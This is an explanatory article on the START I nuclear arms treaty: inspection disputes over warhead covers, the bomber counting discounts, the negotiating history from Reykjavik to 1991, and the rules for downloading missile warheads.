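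The instructions apply this threshold to air-launched cruise missiles and their containers. If no reading was above it, the inspectors could not inspect the object further. The absence of radiation could be enough to classify a cruise missile as non-nuclear, a distinction the treaty makes for cruise missiles but not for reentry vehicles.

### Disputes over covers

The procedure allowed covers that did not prevent inspectors from confirming the number. The two governments disagreed for years about whether particular covers met this test. Most of the published record is American, so the Russian objections are known mainly from US replies.

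Russian inspectors complained first about Minuteman III, which counted as three warheads. The United States maintained that its practices complied with the treaty, but according to the US State Department, it had made several concessions by June 1997. Escorts let the inspectors look at the lower part of the front section through view ports and lifted parts of a safety screen around its base. At one team's request, they also loosened the cords on the soft covers so that the fabric draped over the reentry vehicles. This showed roughly how big the objects were and that the covers weren't hanging over empty space. The United States said this should fully resolve the Russian concerns.

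Russia also objected to how the United States had prepared a Peacekeeper for inspection at F.E. Warren Air Force Base on 14 April 1997. The United States again said it had followed the rules. It gave the other parties a photograph of the front section as the inspectors had seen it and promised to present the missile the same way in future.

The argument over Trident II took longer to settle. The Navy put a hard cover over the front section, and the Russians were not convinced that it ruled out more than eight reentry vehicles. In February 2005 the Americans held a demonstration at Kings Bay, Georgia, and that November they described the resulting procedure in a statement published by the Department of Defense.

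After the usual 15 minutes of viewing, two pairs of inspectors watched staff measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. In the demonstration, this distance had been 23 centimetres for one configuration and 24 for the other. If the new measurements were within three centimetres of the demonstration figure, the inspectors accepted that the cover fitted the missile as it had then. Presumably an extra reentry vehicle would have changed the fit.

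The United States had a similar complaint about Russia's SS-25, which was supposed to carry a single reentry vehicle. Russia held a demonstration at its Vypolzovo missile base in February 2006, and the settlement appears in the US Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007).

This time the inspectors measured the cover. It was 229 centimetres long and held in shape by rigid rings, the larger 134 centimetres across. Its measurements had to be within five percent of those from the demonstration. The inspectors also put their own seals on a cable threaded through the rear ring, so that nobody could take the ring apart, and on a cord whose ends had to stay visible while the cover was on the missile. Afterwards they checked that the seals were intact. The United States evidently worried that Russian crews might show the inspectors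 one cover and then install it differently or use another.

Under both settlements, if all the measurements matched, the inspectors would write that they had "indirectly confirmed" the missile carried no more reentry vehicles than it was counted as carrying. The Trident II report had an asterisk in place of the confirmed number. The confirmation was indirect because the inspectors had checked that a cover fitted as it had once before, and had inferred from this how many reentry vehicles could be underneath.

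These settlements came late. Inspections had started in 1995, but the SS-25 statement dates from May 2007, two and a half years before the treaty expired.

### Was the RS-24 a new missile?

In May 2007 Russia flight-tested the RS-24, a mobile ICBM with multiple warheads. It closely resembled the Topol-M, a single-warhead missile already in service. Russia presented the RS-24 as a new missile, but critics in the United States considered it a Topol-M with added warheads.

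The legality of the test depended on whether the RS-24 was a new type of missile or a version of the Topol-M. A March 2002 US State Department statement lists the Topol-M, under its treaty name "RS-12M Variant 2", as a variant of the SS-25. The Topol-M therefore counted as carrying one warhead, and testing it with two or more would have been a violation. If the RS-24 was a new type, Russia could test it with several reentry vehicles, and the flight-test and 40 percent rules would determine how many warheads it counted as carrying.

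The treaty required a new type of missile to differ physically from the old ones, for example in the length of its first stage or its launch weight. A side claiming a new type had to exhibit the missile so that the other side could check the difference, and for a mobile missile it also had to show features that set the launcher apart. Putting a different front section with more reentry vehicles on an otherwise unchanged missile would not have made it a new type.

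Russia did not put the RS-24 into service until after START I expired in December 2009, so the missile's warheads never entered the treaty's count of deployed forces.

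## Why bombers counted for fewer weapons than they could carry

START I counted a bomber mainly by the kind of nuclear weapon it carried rather than the number. Each heavy bomber counted as one of the 1,600 delivery vehicles each side was allowed, and Article III attributed warheads to it under one of two rules.

A bomber equipped only for bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. The B-1, an American bomber of the 1980s, could carry up to 24 of these weapons, according to The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will Impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990).

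START I counted a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs as ten warheads if it was American and eight if it was Soviet. The treaty also limited American bombers to 20 of these missiles each and Soviet bombers to 16. A bomber carrying the maximum therefore counted as half the warheads it carried.

The discount for cruise missiles applied only to the first 150 American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counted as the largest number of ALCMs that any bomber of its type and variant was equipped to carry.

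| Rule | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |
| Bomber with long-range nuclear ALCMs, up to the threshold | 10 warheads | 8 warheads |
| Threshold | 150 bombers | 180 bombers |
| Most ALCMs allowed on one bomber | 20 | 16 |

The US commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists uses the B-52, the large American bomber that carried the missiles, as an example. A B-52G above the threshold would count as 12 warheads. Some B-52Hs had room for 12 missiles and others for 20, but the United States had declared them all as one variant, so every B-52H above the threshold would count as 20. It could have declared two variants instead, one counted as 12 and the other as 20.

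### How many cruise missiles could go uncounted

The two discounts allowed the two sides nearly equal numbers of uncounted cruise missiles:

- United States: 150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500
- Soviet Union: 180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440

A side could reach these figures only by giving up some missile warheads. At ten each, 150 American bombers would use 1,500 attributed warheads, but a side with its full allowance of missile warheads had only 1,100 left. That was enough for 110 American bombers, which could carry 1,100 uncounted cruise missiles, or 137 Soviet bombers, which could carry 1,096 uncounted ones.

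Neither side was likely to have that many for long. In 1990, Norris and Cochran projected that after START I the United States would have 95 bombers with cruise missiles and the Soviet Union would have 122.

These bombers could carry short-range missiles and bombs as well as air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs). Norris and Cochran credited each Soviet Blackjack, a new supersonic bomber, with six ALCMs, four short-range missiles and four bombs. Under the treaty's final terms, those 14 weapons counted as eight warheads. Long-range ALCMs with two or more nuclear weapons each would have made the undercount larger, but the treaty banned them.

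### From Reykjavik to the final numbers

The Soviet Union had earlier wanted to count every bomber weapon. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* describes a Soviet proposal for a ceiling of 6,000 "nuclear charges" that included the bombs and short-range missiles on American bombers.

Reagan rejected this approach when he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. According to the American record at the National Security Archive, he argued that bomber weapons are not equivalent to missile warheads, because bombers are slow and face unlimited Soviet air defences, and that earlier agreements had not treated them as equivalent. He was willing to put ALCMs under the same ceiling as missile warheads, but not bombs or short-range missiles. To limit those, he offered a separate ceiling of 350 bombers.

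Akhromeyev and Nitze then discussed the details in a working group that ran through the night. The relative value of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines was a main topic, according to the summary of the Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986). Edward Rowny, one of the American negotiators, later recalled that Akhromeyev proposed cutting each side to 6,000 charges. The Americans said they could agree only if the total left out individual bomber weapons. Akhromeyev then suggested counting a bomber that carried only bombs as a single weapon, which delighted the Americans.

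Rowny took some of the credit for this because he had discussed the idea with two Soviet officials the month before. His memory may not be exact. Elsewhere in the same recollections, he describes his idea as counting all the cruise missiles on a bomber as one warhead, a far more generous rule than the one the two sides adopted.

After the meeting, the United States withdrew its offer of a 350-bomber limit. Reagan's instructions to his negotiators, published as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 249*, called the limit "redundant" now that the sides had agreed how to count bombs and short-range missiles. That seems to overstate what the new rule did. A cap of 350 bombers would have firmly limited bomber weapons, but the new rule counted each aircraft as one, so a side could add bombers as long as it had room under the 1,600 and 6,000 ceilings.

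The negotiators took several more years to agree on a number for cruise missiles. At the Washington summit of December 1987, the draft text treated the bomber rule as settled but left the delegations to decide how many ALCMs to attribute to each type of bomber, what counted as long range, and whether to include missiles without nuclear warheads. The word "nuclear-armed" was in brackets, the usual mark of a disputed phrase. According to the Office of the Historian, Akhromeyev asked why, and an American told him that the Soviet side had put the brackets there.

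Under START I, any long-range ALCM of a type first flown from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear. A missile of a newer type did not count as nuclear if it was non-nuclear and the other side could tell it apart from the nuclear kind.

In February 1990 the parties agreed to count existing Soviet cruise-missile bombers as eight warheads each and let them carry up to 12 missiles. Norris and Cochran reproduce a US government summary from that April, in which American bombers count as ten warheads each and may carry 20 missiles. The same terms would have applied to future Soviet bombers. The sides still disagreed about which missiles to count. The United States wanted to count only those with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, while the Soviet Union wanted a threshold of 600 kilometres, which the treaty adopted.

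The final text also dropped the separate terms for future Soviet bombers. All Soviet bombers could carry up to 16 missiles and count as eight, which left up to eight uncounted. Under the February terms, an existing Soviet bomber could have carried four uncounted missiles, against ten on an American one. According to the US commentary, the thresholds were also a compromise, meant to ease Soviet concern that the basic rule undercounted American cruise missiles.

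### The case for the discount

Reagan set out the main argument in another directive soon after Reykjavik, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250*. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, and they could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, which leaves a government under attack very little time to choose a response. The attacker can also predict the damage fairly well, because there are almost no defences and the result depends mostly on whether the equipment works. Reagan concluded that ballistic missiles were uniquely suited to a surprise first strike.

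Bombers take hours to reach their targets, and their commanders can recall them. The success of a bomber attack depends on crews, weather and defences, so an attacker cannot be confident of destroying the other side's forces before they respond. Reagan therefore considered slow systems better suited to retaliation. If each bomber weapon used up less of a treaty's warhead limit than each missile warhead, both countries would have a reason to shift towards forces less useful for striking first.

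The slowness of bombers is a good argument for some discount, but it does not explain why the treaty counted bombers with air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) so differently from those without. ALCMs are also slow, so a B-52 with 20 of them is no better suited to a surprise attack than a B-1 with 20 bombs. Yet the treaty counted the B-52 as ten warheads and the B-1 as one.

Air defences explain more of the difference. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty tightly limited defences against missiles, but both countries could build as many fighters and anti-aircraft missiles as they liked. A crew with bombs has to fly through these defences to reach the target, while a crew with cruise missiles can release them from a distance and turn back, so a larger share of the bombs would probably be lost.

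The size of the discount is harder to defend on these grounds. If the count of one were an estimate of how many weapons would get through, a bomber carrying 24 would have to lose about 96 percent of them. The Air Force would hardly have wanted new bombers for that mission if it had expected such losses. The argument is weakest for the B-2, which also counted as one even though it was designed to avoid Soviet radars.

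American officials had another reason to like the rule. Reagan acknowledged in his directive that the Soviet Union had the advantage in ballistic missile warheads. The United States was ahead in bombers, with 4,500 bomber weapons in 1990 to the Soviet Union's 1,228, by Norris and Cochran's estimate. A treaty that cut missiles deeply and bombers lightly therefore suited the United States whether or not the stability argument was right.

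### Was verification an excuse?

The other justification was the practical difficulty of counting a bomber's weapons. A bomber can carry a different mix of weapons on each mission, and satellites cannot see inside it. Even an inspector who finds an empty bomb bay learns little about what the crew would load in a war.

Norris and Cochran did not accept this. They wrote that the parties had agreed to the count of one "primarily because of alleged verification difficulties", and that these should not become an "excuse" for exempting bomber weapons from deep cuts. They wanted the next treaty to count every bomb and missile.

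The case for a higher count was strong, since the negotiators had already dealt with uncertainty about missile loads by agreeing on a number for each type. They could have done the same for bombers, with perhaps 16 for the B-1. Uncertainty about individual loads is a reason to use a fixed number, but it doesn't favour a low one.

The rules for cruise missiles also weaken the claim that verification required the discount. Article XI, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, required each side to exhibit its cruise-missile bombers to the other and show the largest number of ALCMs for which each type and variant was equipped. The treaty used that number to count American bombers beyond the 150th. The negotiators could have used it for the first 150 too, but they chose to discount them.

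There was some justification for the lower count. Inspectors could check a sample of real missile front sections, but on a bomber they could have checked only the fittings, and a large bomb bay might accept more racks later. The Washington Post reported that the Air Force had a limited ability to refuel very heavy bombers on the way to Soviet targets, so a count based on full capacity would also have been too high for many aircraft. It would have included phantom bombs, like the phantom warheads that worried analysts of Trident II.

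A sensible estimate for a bomber without cruise missiles might thus have been well below 24 weapons, but it would have been well above one. Norris and Cochran seem right that verification cannot account for most of the gap. Most of it must come from the stability argument and the Americans' refusal at Reykjavik to accept the 6,000 ceiling on any other terms.

### Sorting bombers into categories

A cruise-missile bomber counted as up to 20 warheads and any other nuclear bomber counted as one, so each side needed to tell the two types apart. The U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex* sorts heavy bombers into categories by their armament or purpose.

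| Category | Attributed warheads | Limit outside the 1,600 and 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs | 10 or 8, more above the threshold | None |
| Equipped for other nuclear weapons | 1 | None |
| Equipped for non-nuclear weapons | 0 | 75, shared with training aircraft and former bombers |
| Training | 0 | Part of the same 75 |
| Test | 0 | 20 |

Former heavy bombers, which also counted toward the shared limit of 75, were tankers, reconnaissance planes or jamming aircraft built on a bomber's airframe. They were not allowed to carry weapons for attacking ground targets.

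If any bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles, the treaty counted all bombers of that type as equipped for them, unless a bomber lacked the equipment and was "distinguishable" from those that had it. The differences had to be visible to satellites or, if the satellite evidence was inconclusive, to inspectors. A B-52 without the equipment could therefore count as one warhead, but it counted as a cruise-missile bomber if it looked the same as a B-52 that had it.

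A bomber type was not assumed to be equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) if none had been flight-tested from it. This exempted the B-2, as long as the United States did not test such a missile on it.

As a safeguard, the parties also had to keep bombers with cruise missiles, bombers with other nuclear weapons and non-nuclear bombers at separate bases, and store long-range nuclear ALCMs at least 100 kilometres from the bases of the last two groups. To put cruise missiles on bombers it had declared without them, a side would have to move either the missiles or the aircraft, giving the other side a better chance of noticing.

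According to the US commentary, one of seven legally binding letters signed in Moscow on 30 and 31 July 1991 set out detailed provisions to give confidence that the B-1 was not equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs. The Soviet side had good reason to ask for this, because the Air Force had earlier planned to put cruise missiles on the B-1 as well as the B-52. The 97 B-1s would count as 97 warheads without these missiles and at least 970 with them.

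Some Soviet aircraft were not counted at all. The parties exempted 37 naval Bear Ds after the Soviet side gave assurances that these planes were only for maritime operations. Exhibitions would check those assurances. The parties also exempted three old Bison bombers that carried oversized cargo, including parts of the Soviet space shuttle. The Backfire, whose status the two countries had argued about for years, was covered by a separate political declaration and did not count as a heavy bomber.

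### Changing a bomber's role

A side could lower its count by converting bombers, but the treaty did not allow it to reverse the conversions. Once a side removed a bomber's cruise-missile equipment, it could not reinstall it. A non-nuclear bomber could not return to a nuclear role, and training aircraft and former bombers could not become ordinary bombers again.

To move a bomber to a new category, its owner had to follow agreed procedures and allow an inspection. The change took effect once the inspection was complete, or after a 20-day period if the other side did not inspect the bomber.

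Conversion in the other direction was simpler. If a bomber had never carried long-range nuclear ALCMs, its owner could add them and notify the other side. The higher count applied as soon as the aircraft left the workshop. There were no special procedures because, as the US commentary puts it, "there is no cheating scenario in such a conversion"; neither side would gain by falsely claiming to have more warheads.

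The non-nuclear category was the most attractive because its aircraft did not count toward the limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. In early 1990 the United States wanted to set aside 115 B-52s for conventional missions. The Soviet Union would agree to such conversions only if the United States accepted the Soviet range limit for ALCMs. The final ceiling of 75 also covered training aircraft and former bombers, so the United States could set aside considerably fewer B-52s than it had asked for.

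The B-52 also carried a conventional cruise missile, used in several wars, that looked the same from outside as the nuclear version. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* (2000) explains that the Air Force would have to remove a B-52's missile mountings to prove that it could no longer launch the nuclear missile. The bomber would then be unable to launch the conventional one too, and no other American aircraft could launch it. Officials hoped to agree with Russia on a way to tell the two missiles apart, but earlier attempts had failed.

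### What each air force had reason to keep or buy

Suppose a government has 100 attributed warheads left under the ceiling. It could use them in several ways:

- Ten Peacekeeper missiles would carry 100 reentry vehicles.
- Ten B-52Hs could carry 200 cruise missiles.
- A hundred B-1s with 16 bombs each could carry 1,600 bombs.

The bombers in the last example would use 100 delivery vehicles instead of ten, but the limit on delivery vehicles left room for more. Norris and Cochran projected that the United States would have 1,456 delivery vehicles after the reductions, 144 below the limit. The country's attributed warheads would be 93 below their limit. It could therefore have added 93 more B-2s, which would have carried 1,674 weapons at 18 each.

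Projections for 1998 show how differently the rules treated each aircraft. The H version of the Bear, a large Soviet propeller bomber, carried cruise missiles.

| Bomber | Aircraft | Attributed warheads | Projected actual weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| B-52H | 95 | 950 | 1,900 |
| B-1B | 97 | 97 | 1,550 |
| B-2 | 36 | 36 | 648 |
| **Soviet Union** | | | |
| Blackjack | 32 | 320 | 640 |
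| Bear H | 90 | 720 | 1,080 |
| Bear G | 45 | 45 | 270 |

These figures use the terms of early 1990. Under the final treaty, the 32 Blackjacks would have counted as 256 warheads and could have carried at most 512 ALCMs.

The counting rules gave cruise-missile bombers a discount compared with missiles, but what Norris and Cochran called a "penalty" compared with other bombers. A 1986 memorandum from Nitze's files, published by the U.S. State Department, had predicted that the rules would discourage air-launched cruise missiles and favour bombers with bombs and short-range missiles.

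The Air Force had once intended to deploy about 3,000 cruise missiles on B-52s and B-1s, but by 1990 it no longer planned to put them on the B-1. The remaining B-52Hs could carry about 1,900, enough for all of its roughly 1,600 existing ALCMs. Putting cruise missiles on all 97 B-1s would have added 873 attributed warheads to the U.S. total under START, the same number as 109 Trident II missiles. The treaty was probably not the only reason for the change, because the Air Force was also retiring older B-52s.

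The treaty barely limited bombers that carried bombs and short-range missiles. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (1990) compared three ways for the United States to comply. The most ambitious included 132 B-2s, which would have counted as only 132 of the 6,000 warheads allowed. The middle option had 66 B-2s and the cheapest had 15. All three kept the 97 B-1s, while the two larger plans retired every B-52. The office warned that the number of actual warheads could vary considerably if, for example, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its bomber force.

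The Washington Post blamed "deliberate undercounting" for leaving the United States free to build 1,633 new short-range attack missiles, at least 1,200 advanced cruise missiles and thousands of bombs. It added that spending plans would set the real limits, and for the B-2 that proved correct. Each B-2 counted for little under the treaty, but the United States still had to pay for it. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cut the planned fleet from 132 to 75 in April 1990, and by 2000 the Air Force had only 21.

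By then the Air Force had moved all its B-1Bs to conventional missions. It had little reason under the treaty to formally convert them, since each one counted as a single warhead anyway and the ceiling of 75 was too low to cover the whole fleet.

The discount's value became clearer when the two governments considered lowering the ceilings and counting bombers at their full loads. In May 2000 General Michael Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, told a Senate committee that his service would need "counting-rule relief". New START later went further than START I by counting every bomber as one warhead, including those with cruise missiles (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule*, 2010).

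## How warheads could be removed from missiles for credit

START I automatically counted bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could. To lower the count for its missiles, a side had to download them, which meant removing reentry vehicles and meeting a list of conditions.

A side that downloaded could keep more missiles under the same ceiling. Mehuron, in *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal*, charts an American force of 50 Peacekeepers, 500 Minuteman IIIs and 18 Trident submarines, apparently the one planned for START I. At the numbers in the MOU, that force would have counted as:

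(50 × 10) + (500 × 3) + (18 × 24 × 8) = 500 + 1,500 + 3,456 = 5,456

This is 556 over the limit of 4,900 missile warheads. To get under it by scrapping missiles, the United States would have had to give up 186 Minuteman IIIs. The chart instead shows all 500 with a total of 900 warheads, which brings the force down to 4,856. One way to reach 900 is to leave 200 missiles at three warheads and cut the other 300 to one.

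There was also a strategic argument for downloading. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten by hitting one silo. In *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush* (June 1991), Gorbachev recalled that the two presidents had agreed a year earlier to work towards fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle. He wrote that if START I banned downloading, a country that wanted this would have to build new missiles instead of altering its existing ones, which would be wasteful and prolong the arms race.

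### Why empty places worried the other side

Removing a reentry vehicle leaves an empty place on the missile, and the country can keep the warhead in storage, since START I did not limit stored warheads. A country's upload potential is the number of warheads it could quickly add to the missiles and bombers it already has. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The New START Treaty* (2010) also includes in this total the warheads a country could add by putting missiles into empty launchers.

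Suppose a Minuteman III carries one reentry vehicle but counts as three warheads. The two empty places are already in the treaty total, so filling them would not take the United States over any limit. If the missile counts as one warhead instead, the United States can use the other two warheads of its allowance elsewhere, perhaps on a submarine. Refilling the empty places would then put the country two warheads over the limit, or 1,000 over if it did this with 500 missiles.

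President Bush described the major problem with downloading in *Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev*, which Secretary of State James Baker handed over on 7 June 1991. Removed warheads "could readily be replaced", he wrote, and the strategic balance could change quickly and unpredictably. He acknowledged that the numbers agreed in 1987 already left some uncertainty about what each side's missiles could carry, but he did not want to add much more.

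Gorbachev answered that a side could replace the platform that holds a missile's reentry vehicles with one that could not hold the original number. He also argued that reloading missiles would take more time and work than fitting cruise missiles to the American B-1Bs. The Soviet Union had agreed not to count 95 of these planes as cruise-missile bombers, although each could carry 20 cruise missiles, or 1,900 in all.

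The comparison was awkward for the United States because the treaty allowed a larger reserve on bombers than either side was proposing for its missiles. But the comparison did not fully answer Bush, since the American argument about slow bombers implied that 1,900 extra cruise missiles would be much less useful in a surprise attack than 1,900 extra missile warheads.

Neither letter gives an estimate, in days or months, of how long refilling the missiles would take. The time would depend heavily on how many missiles the crews could work on at once. Refilling 500 missiles would take 500 days at one missile a day, but 50 days at ten a day. The time would also depend on whether the old platforms were still in place, or at least in a warehouse.

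### The SS-N-18

The hardest case was the submarine-launched SS-N-18, which the Soviet Union had already downloaded. The December 1987 list gives it seven warheads. In the treaty data exchange, the Soviet side put it at three. Baker objected when he met the Soviet foreign minister in Houston in December 1990.

In *Letter From Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze to Secretary of State Baker*, Eduard Shevardnadze replied at the end of that month that the Soviet Union had tested the missile with two front ends, one for seven reentry vehicles and one for three. About three quarters of the deployed missiles had the three-vehicle version. His government had nevertheless declared seven in 1987 because it followed the principle of counting the most reentry vehicles a missile had been tested with.

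The Soviet Navy then replaced the remaining seven-warhead front ends. By 1 September 1990, the date of the treaty's first data, every SS-N-18 carried three warheads. A launch in August had used up the last of the old front ends. Shevardnadze wrote that the new design could not carry more than three warheads, and that the Soviet Union neither produced the old front ends nor planned to. He invited the Americans to check the missiles during inspections. But inspecting the missiles could not show that every old front end was gone, so the United States had to rely largely on his word for that.

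Gorbachev later supplied a figure that makes it possible to compare the paper reduction with the real one. Just 64 missiles had still carried seven warheads before the final change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives 672 attributed warheads for the SS-N-18 in September 1990, which at three each means 224 missiles. For a force of that size:

| | Calculation | Warheads |
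|---|---|---|
| Count under the 1987 list | 224 × 7 | 1,568 |
| Actual warheads before the last replacements | (160 × 3) + (64 × 7) | 928 |
| Actual warheads afterwards | 224 × 3 | 672 |

The attributed number fell by 896, but the actual number fell by only 256. The other 640 warheads had been attributed to the missiles but were not actually on them, because of the counting method the Soviet Union itself preferred.

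Gorbachev wanted the treaty simply to record that the SS-N-18 now had three warheads. Bush argued that any departure from the 1987 numbers added to the uncertainty, so the missile should be part of the general bargain on downloading.

In the end the MOU listed the SS-N-18 at three warheads, but the treaty reduced the Soviet Union's downloading allowance by four warheads for every SS-N-18 it had deployed, including the 160 that had always carried three. According to the US commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union could not take credit for reducing the SS-N-18 any further.

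### The bargaining of June and July 1991

According to Gorbachev, the United States was the first to propose changing the declared numbers. By 1991, however, it was trying to restrict such changes.

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1991) reports that the Soviet side proposed at Houston to let each country download two types of missile by up to five warheads apiece, with a total of 1,250. The SS-N-18 would be separate. Bush's June letter offered much less, allowing only one type for each side. The United States could take one or two warheads off its Minuteman IIIs, and the Soviet Union could count its SS-N-18s at three. Anything more would need a new agreement after the treaty entered into force.

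Gorbachev replied within about a week. He reduced the limits to four warheads per missile and 750 in total, but he now wanted to exclude Minuteman III from the total, as well as the SS-N-18. The United States could cut all its Minuteman IIIs to one or two warheads each before the treaty took effect, provided it fitted new platforms and destroyed the old ones.

The table shows the most warheads each side could have removed under these terms, assuming 500 Minuteman IIIs and 224 SS-N-18s. The Soviet column includes the 896 for the SS-N-18.

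| Terms | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet offer at Houston, December 1990 | 1,250 | 2,146 |
| Bush's offer, June 1991 | 1,000 | 896 |
| Gorbachev's offer, June 1991 | 1,750 | 1,646 |
| Settlement, July 1991 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

American officials were not interested in the extra room. The State Department commented that Gorbachev was trying to expand American rights instead of reducing Soviet ones, a step away from what Washington wanted. It also disliked the demand for new platforms, which the United States had rejected before because it planned to download Minuteman III without changing the platforms.

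Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, settled the matter in four days of talks that July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports*, the American position was 1,000 warheads and the Soviets initially demanded more than 2,150, close to the Houston total in the table. The two sides agreed on 1,250, much nearer the American figure. The Soviet side did better on the number of missile types, since each country could download up to three.

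Edward Rowny, the former negotiator, was more critical of how Bush had reached this point. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he recalled that Bush had told Gorbachev the American "bottom line" on each major issue shortly before the July talks, to the dismay of the US team in Geneva. On downloading, at least, the United States does not seem to have lost badly. After the SS-N-18 was counted against its allowance, the Soviet Union could remove 354 more warheads for credit, compared with 750 under its June offer and 1,250 under the Houston offer. The United States gave way on the Minuteman III platforms.

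### The conditions

Article III, paragraph 5, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, sets out the final conditions. Each one either limited the number of empty warhead places or made them harder to refill.

- **Existing types only.** Neither side could download a new type of missile. Otherwise it could have built one with room for many warheads and then used downloading to get around the 40 percent rule. The White House (1991) said in its fact sheet on the treaty that the ban extended to heavy ICBMs, so the SS-18 had to stay at ten.
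- **A total of 1,250.** This was the most either side could have credited to it at any one time. It put a ceiling on how far a country could exceed its attributed total by refilling downloaded missiles.
- **A short list of types.** The United States could download Minuteman III and two other types. The Soviet Union could download two types besides the SS-N-18. Once a side had chosen its two, it could not add a third, which kept down the number of missiles whose reduced loads the other side had to watch.
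- **No more than 500 on the other two types.** Minuteman III and the SS-N-18 were outside this limit. If a side retired some of its other downloaded missiles, it could download more of the same two types, as long as it stayed within 500.
- **At most four fewer warheads per missile.** A Peacekeeper could go from ten to six and a Trident II from eight to four. This prevented a side from presenting a ten-warhead missile as a single-warhead one and keeping nine places to refill. Minuteman III could lose at most two anyway, since the missile started with three.
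- **One number at each base or ocean.** All ICBMs of one type at a base had to have the same attributed number. So did all SLBMs of one type on submarines based next to the same ocean. If some silos at a base held three-warhead missiles and others held one-warhead missiles of the same type, crews would have had the parts and weapons for the larger load close at hand, and could have switched missiles between silos.
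- **A new platform.** For most types, a side had to destroy the old platform and fit a new one if it removed more than two reentry vehicles. For Minuteman III it had to do so even if it removed one.

The United States also had to complete any Minuteman III reductions within seven years of the treaty's entry into force, by 5 December 2001.

A side that downloaded an ICBM to six warheads also could not give any new type of ICBM more than six, and the same rule applied to SLBMs. This discouraged a side from downloading old missiles to free up warheads for a new one with a large load. Downloading Minuteman III or the SS-N-18 did not trigger the cap, so the United States could cut Minuteman III to one warhead without limiting its new ICBMs to one warhead each.

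The parties left the platform rule vague, although it looked like the strongest safeguard against reloading. A country whose platforms couldn't hold the old number of warheads would have to build and fit hundreds of new ones first. According to the US commentary, the parties never defined "reentry vehicle platform" or tried to agree on what a side had to destroy. Each side could decide for itself, depending on the missile's design, and the treaty had no procedure for verifying the destruction. Article III also doesn't state how many warheads the new platform may hold, although Gorbachev had proposed one that physically could not hold the old number.

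A country that wanted to cheat could therefore have hidden old platforms or built new ones with spare places. It would still have had to load the reentry vehicles onto the missiles without inspectors catching it, and the rule of one number per base made that harder. If inspectors found three reentry vehicles on a Minuteman III at a base where the number was one, the country could not claim that they had picked one of the three-warhead missiles.

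### How much room each side had

The Soviet Union started with much of its allowance already gone:

- Used by the SS-N-18: 224 × 4 = 896
- Left for two other types: 1,250 − 896 = 354

The allowance left for other missile types could grow as the Soviet Union retired SS-N-18s, because only deployed missiles counted against it. By July 1998 Russia had 208 SS-N-18s, with 624 warheads attributed to them. These missiles used 832 of the allowance, leaving 418. The full 500 for other types would become available only when the SS-N-18 force fell to 187 missiles.

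The SS-N-23, with 112 missiles at four warheads each, shows how the conditions worked together. Every submarine that carried it was based next to the same ocean, so the Soviet Union had to download all the missiles or none. Removing one warhead from each missile would have used 112 of the 354-warhead allowance. Removing three from each would have used 336, but the navy would then have had to replace every platform and could not have given any new submarine missile more than one warhead.

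The United States had more choice, because Minuteman III used up the allowance only if the Air Force downloaded it:

| Minuteman III (500 missiles) | Credit used | Left within the 1,250 | Usable on two other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at three | 0 | 1,250 | 500 |
| From three to two | 500 | 750 | 500 |
| From three to one | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

The Navy's earlier proposal to count Trident II at six warheads would have removed 1,008 from a fleet of 21 submarines, about twice the 500 that the rules allowed for other types. That limit would have permitted the full cut of four warheads per missile on only 125 missiles, about five submarines' worth. The one-ocean rule would have prevented even this if those submarines shared an ocean with others that carried Trident II at eight.

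### Carrying fewer warheads without credit

A side had to follow these rules only if it wanted the removal to lower its count. START I banned only loads above the attributed number, so a side that left its count unchanged could remove as many reentry vehicles as it liked from any missile, keep the old platform, mix different loads at one base, and put the reentry vehicles back whenever it wanted.

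Credited downloading was supposed to be permanent. Neither side could raise an attributed number, so a Minuteman III reduced to one warhead had to stay at one for as long as the treaty was in force.

At first the United States did not use its right to claim credit for removing warheads. The Arms Control Association's figures for July 1998 give 1,950 warheads for Minuteman III, which equals 650 missiles at the original three each. The figures for the other American missiles also match their original warhead numbers. The 1,920 warheads for Trident II, for example, equal 240 missiles at eight each. The Russian figures are consistent with no credited reductions beyond the SS-N-18. The 1,008 warheads for the SS-19 equal 168 missiles at six each, and the SS-N-23 still had 448 warheads, as in 1990.

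Actual loads were falling by the end of the treaty. In 2010 the Union of Concerned Scientists reported that most Minuteman IIIs carried one warhead, about 50 carried two, and Trident missiles carried four on average. The Navy could not have obtained credit for halving the load across its Trident fleet, because of the 500-warhead limit on such credit. It could remove the warheads without credit as long as the United States had room to keep counting them under the 6,000 ceiling.

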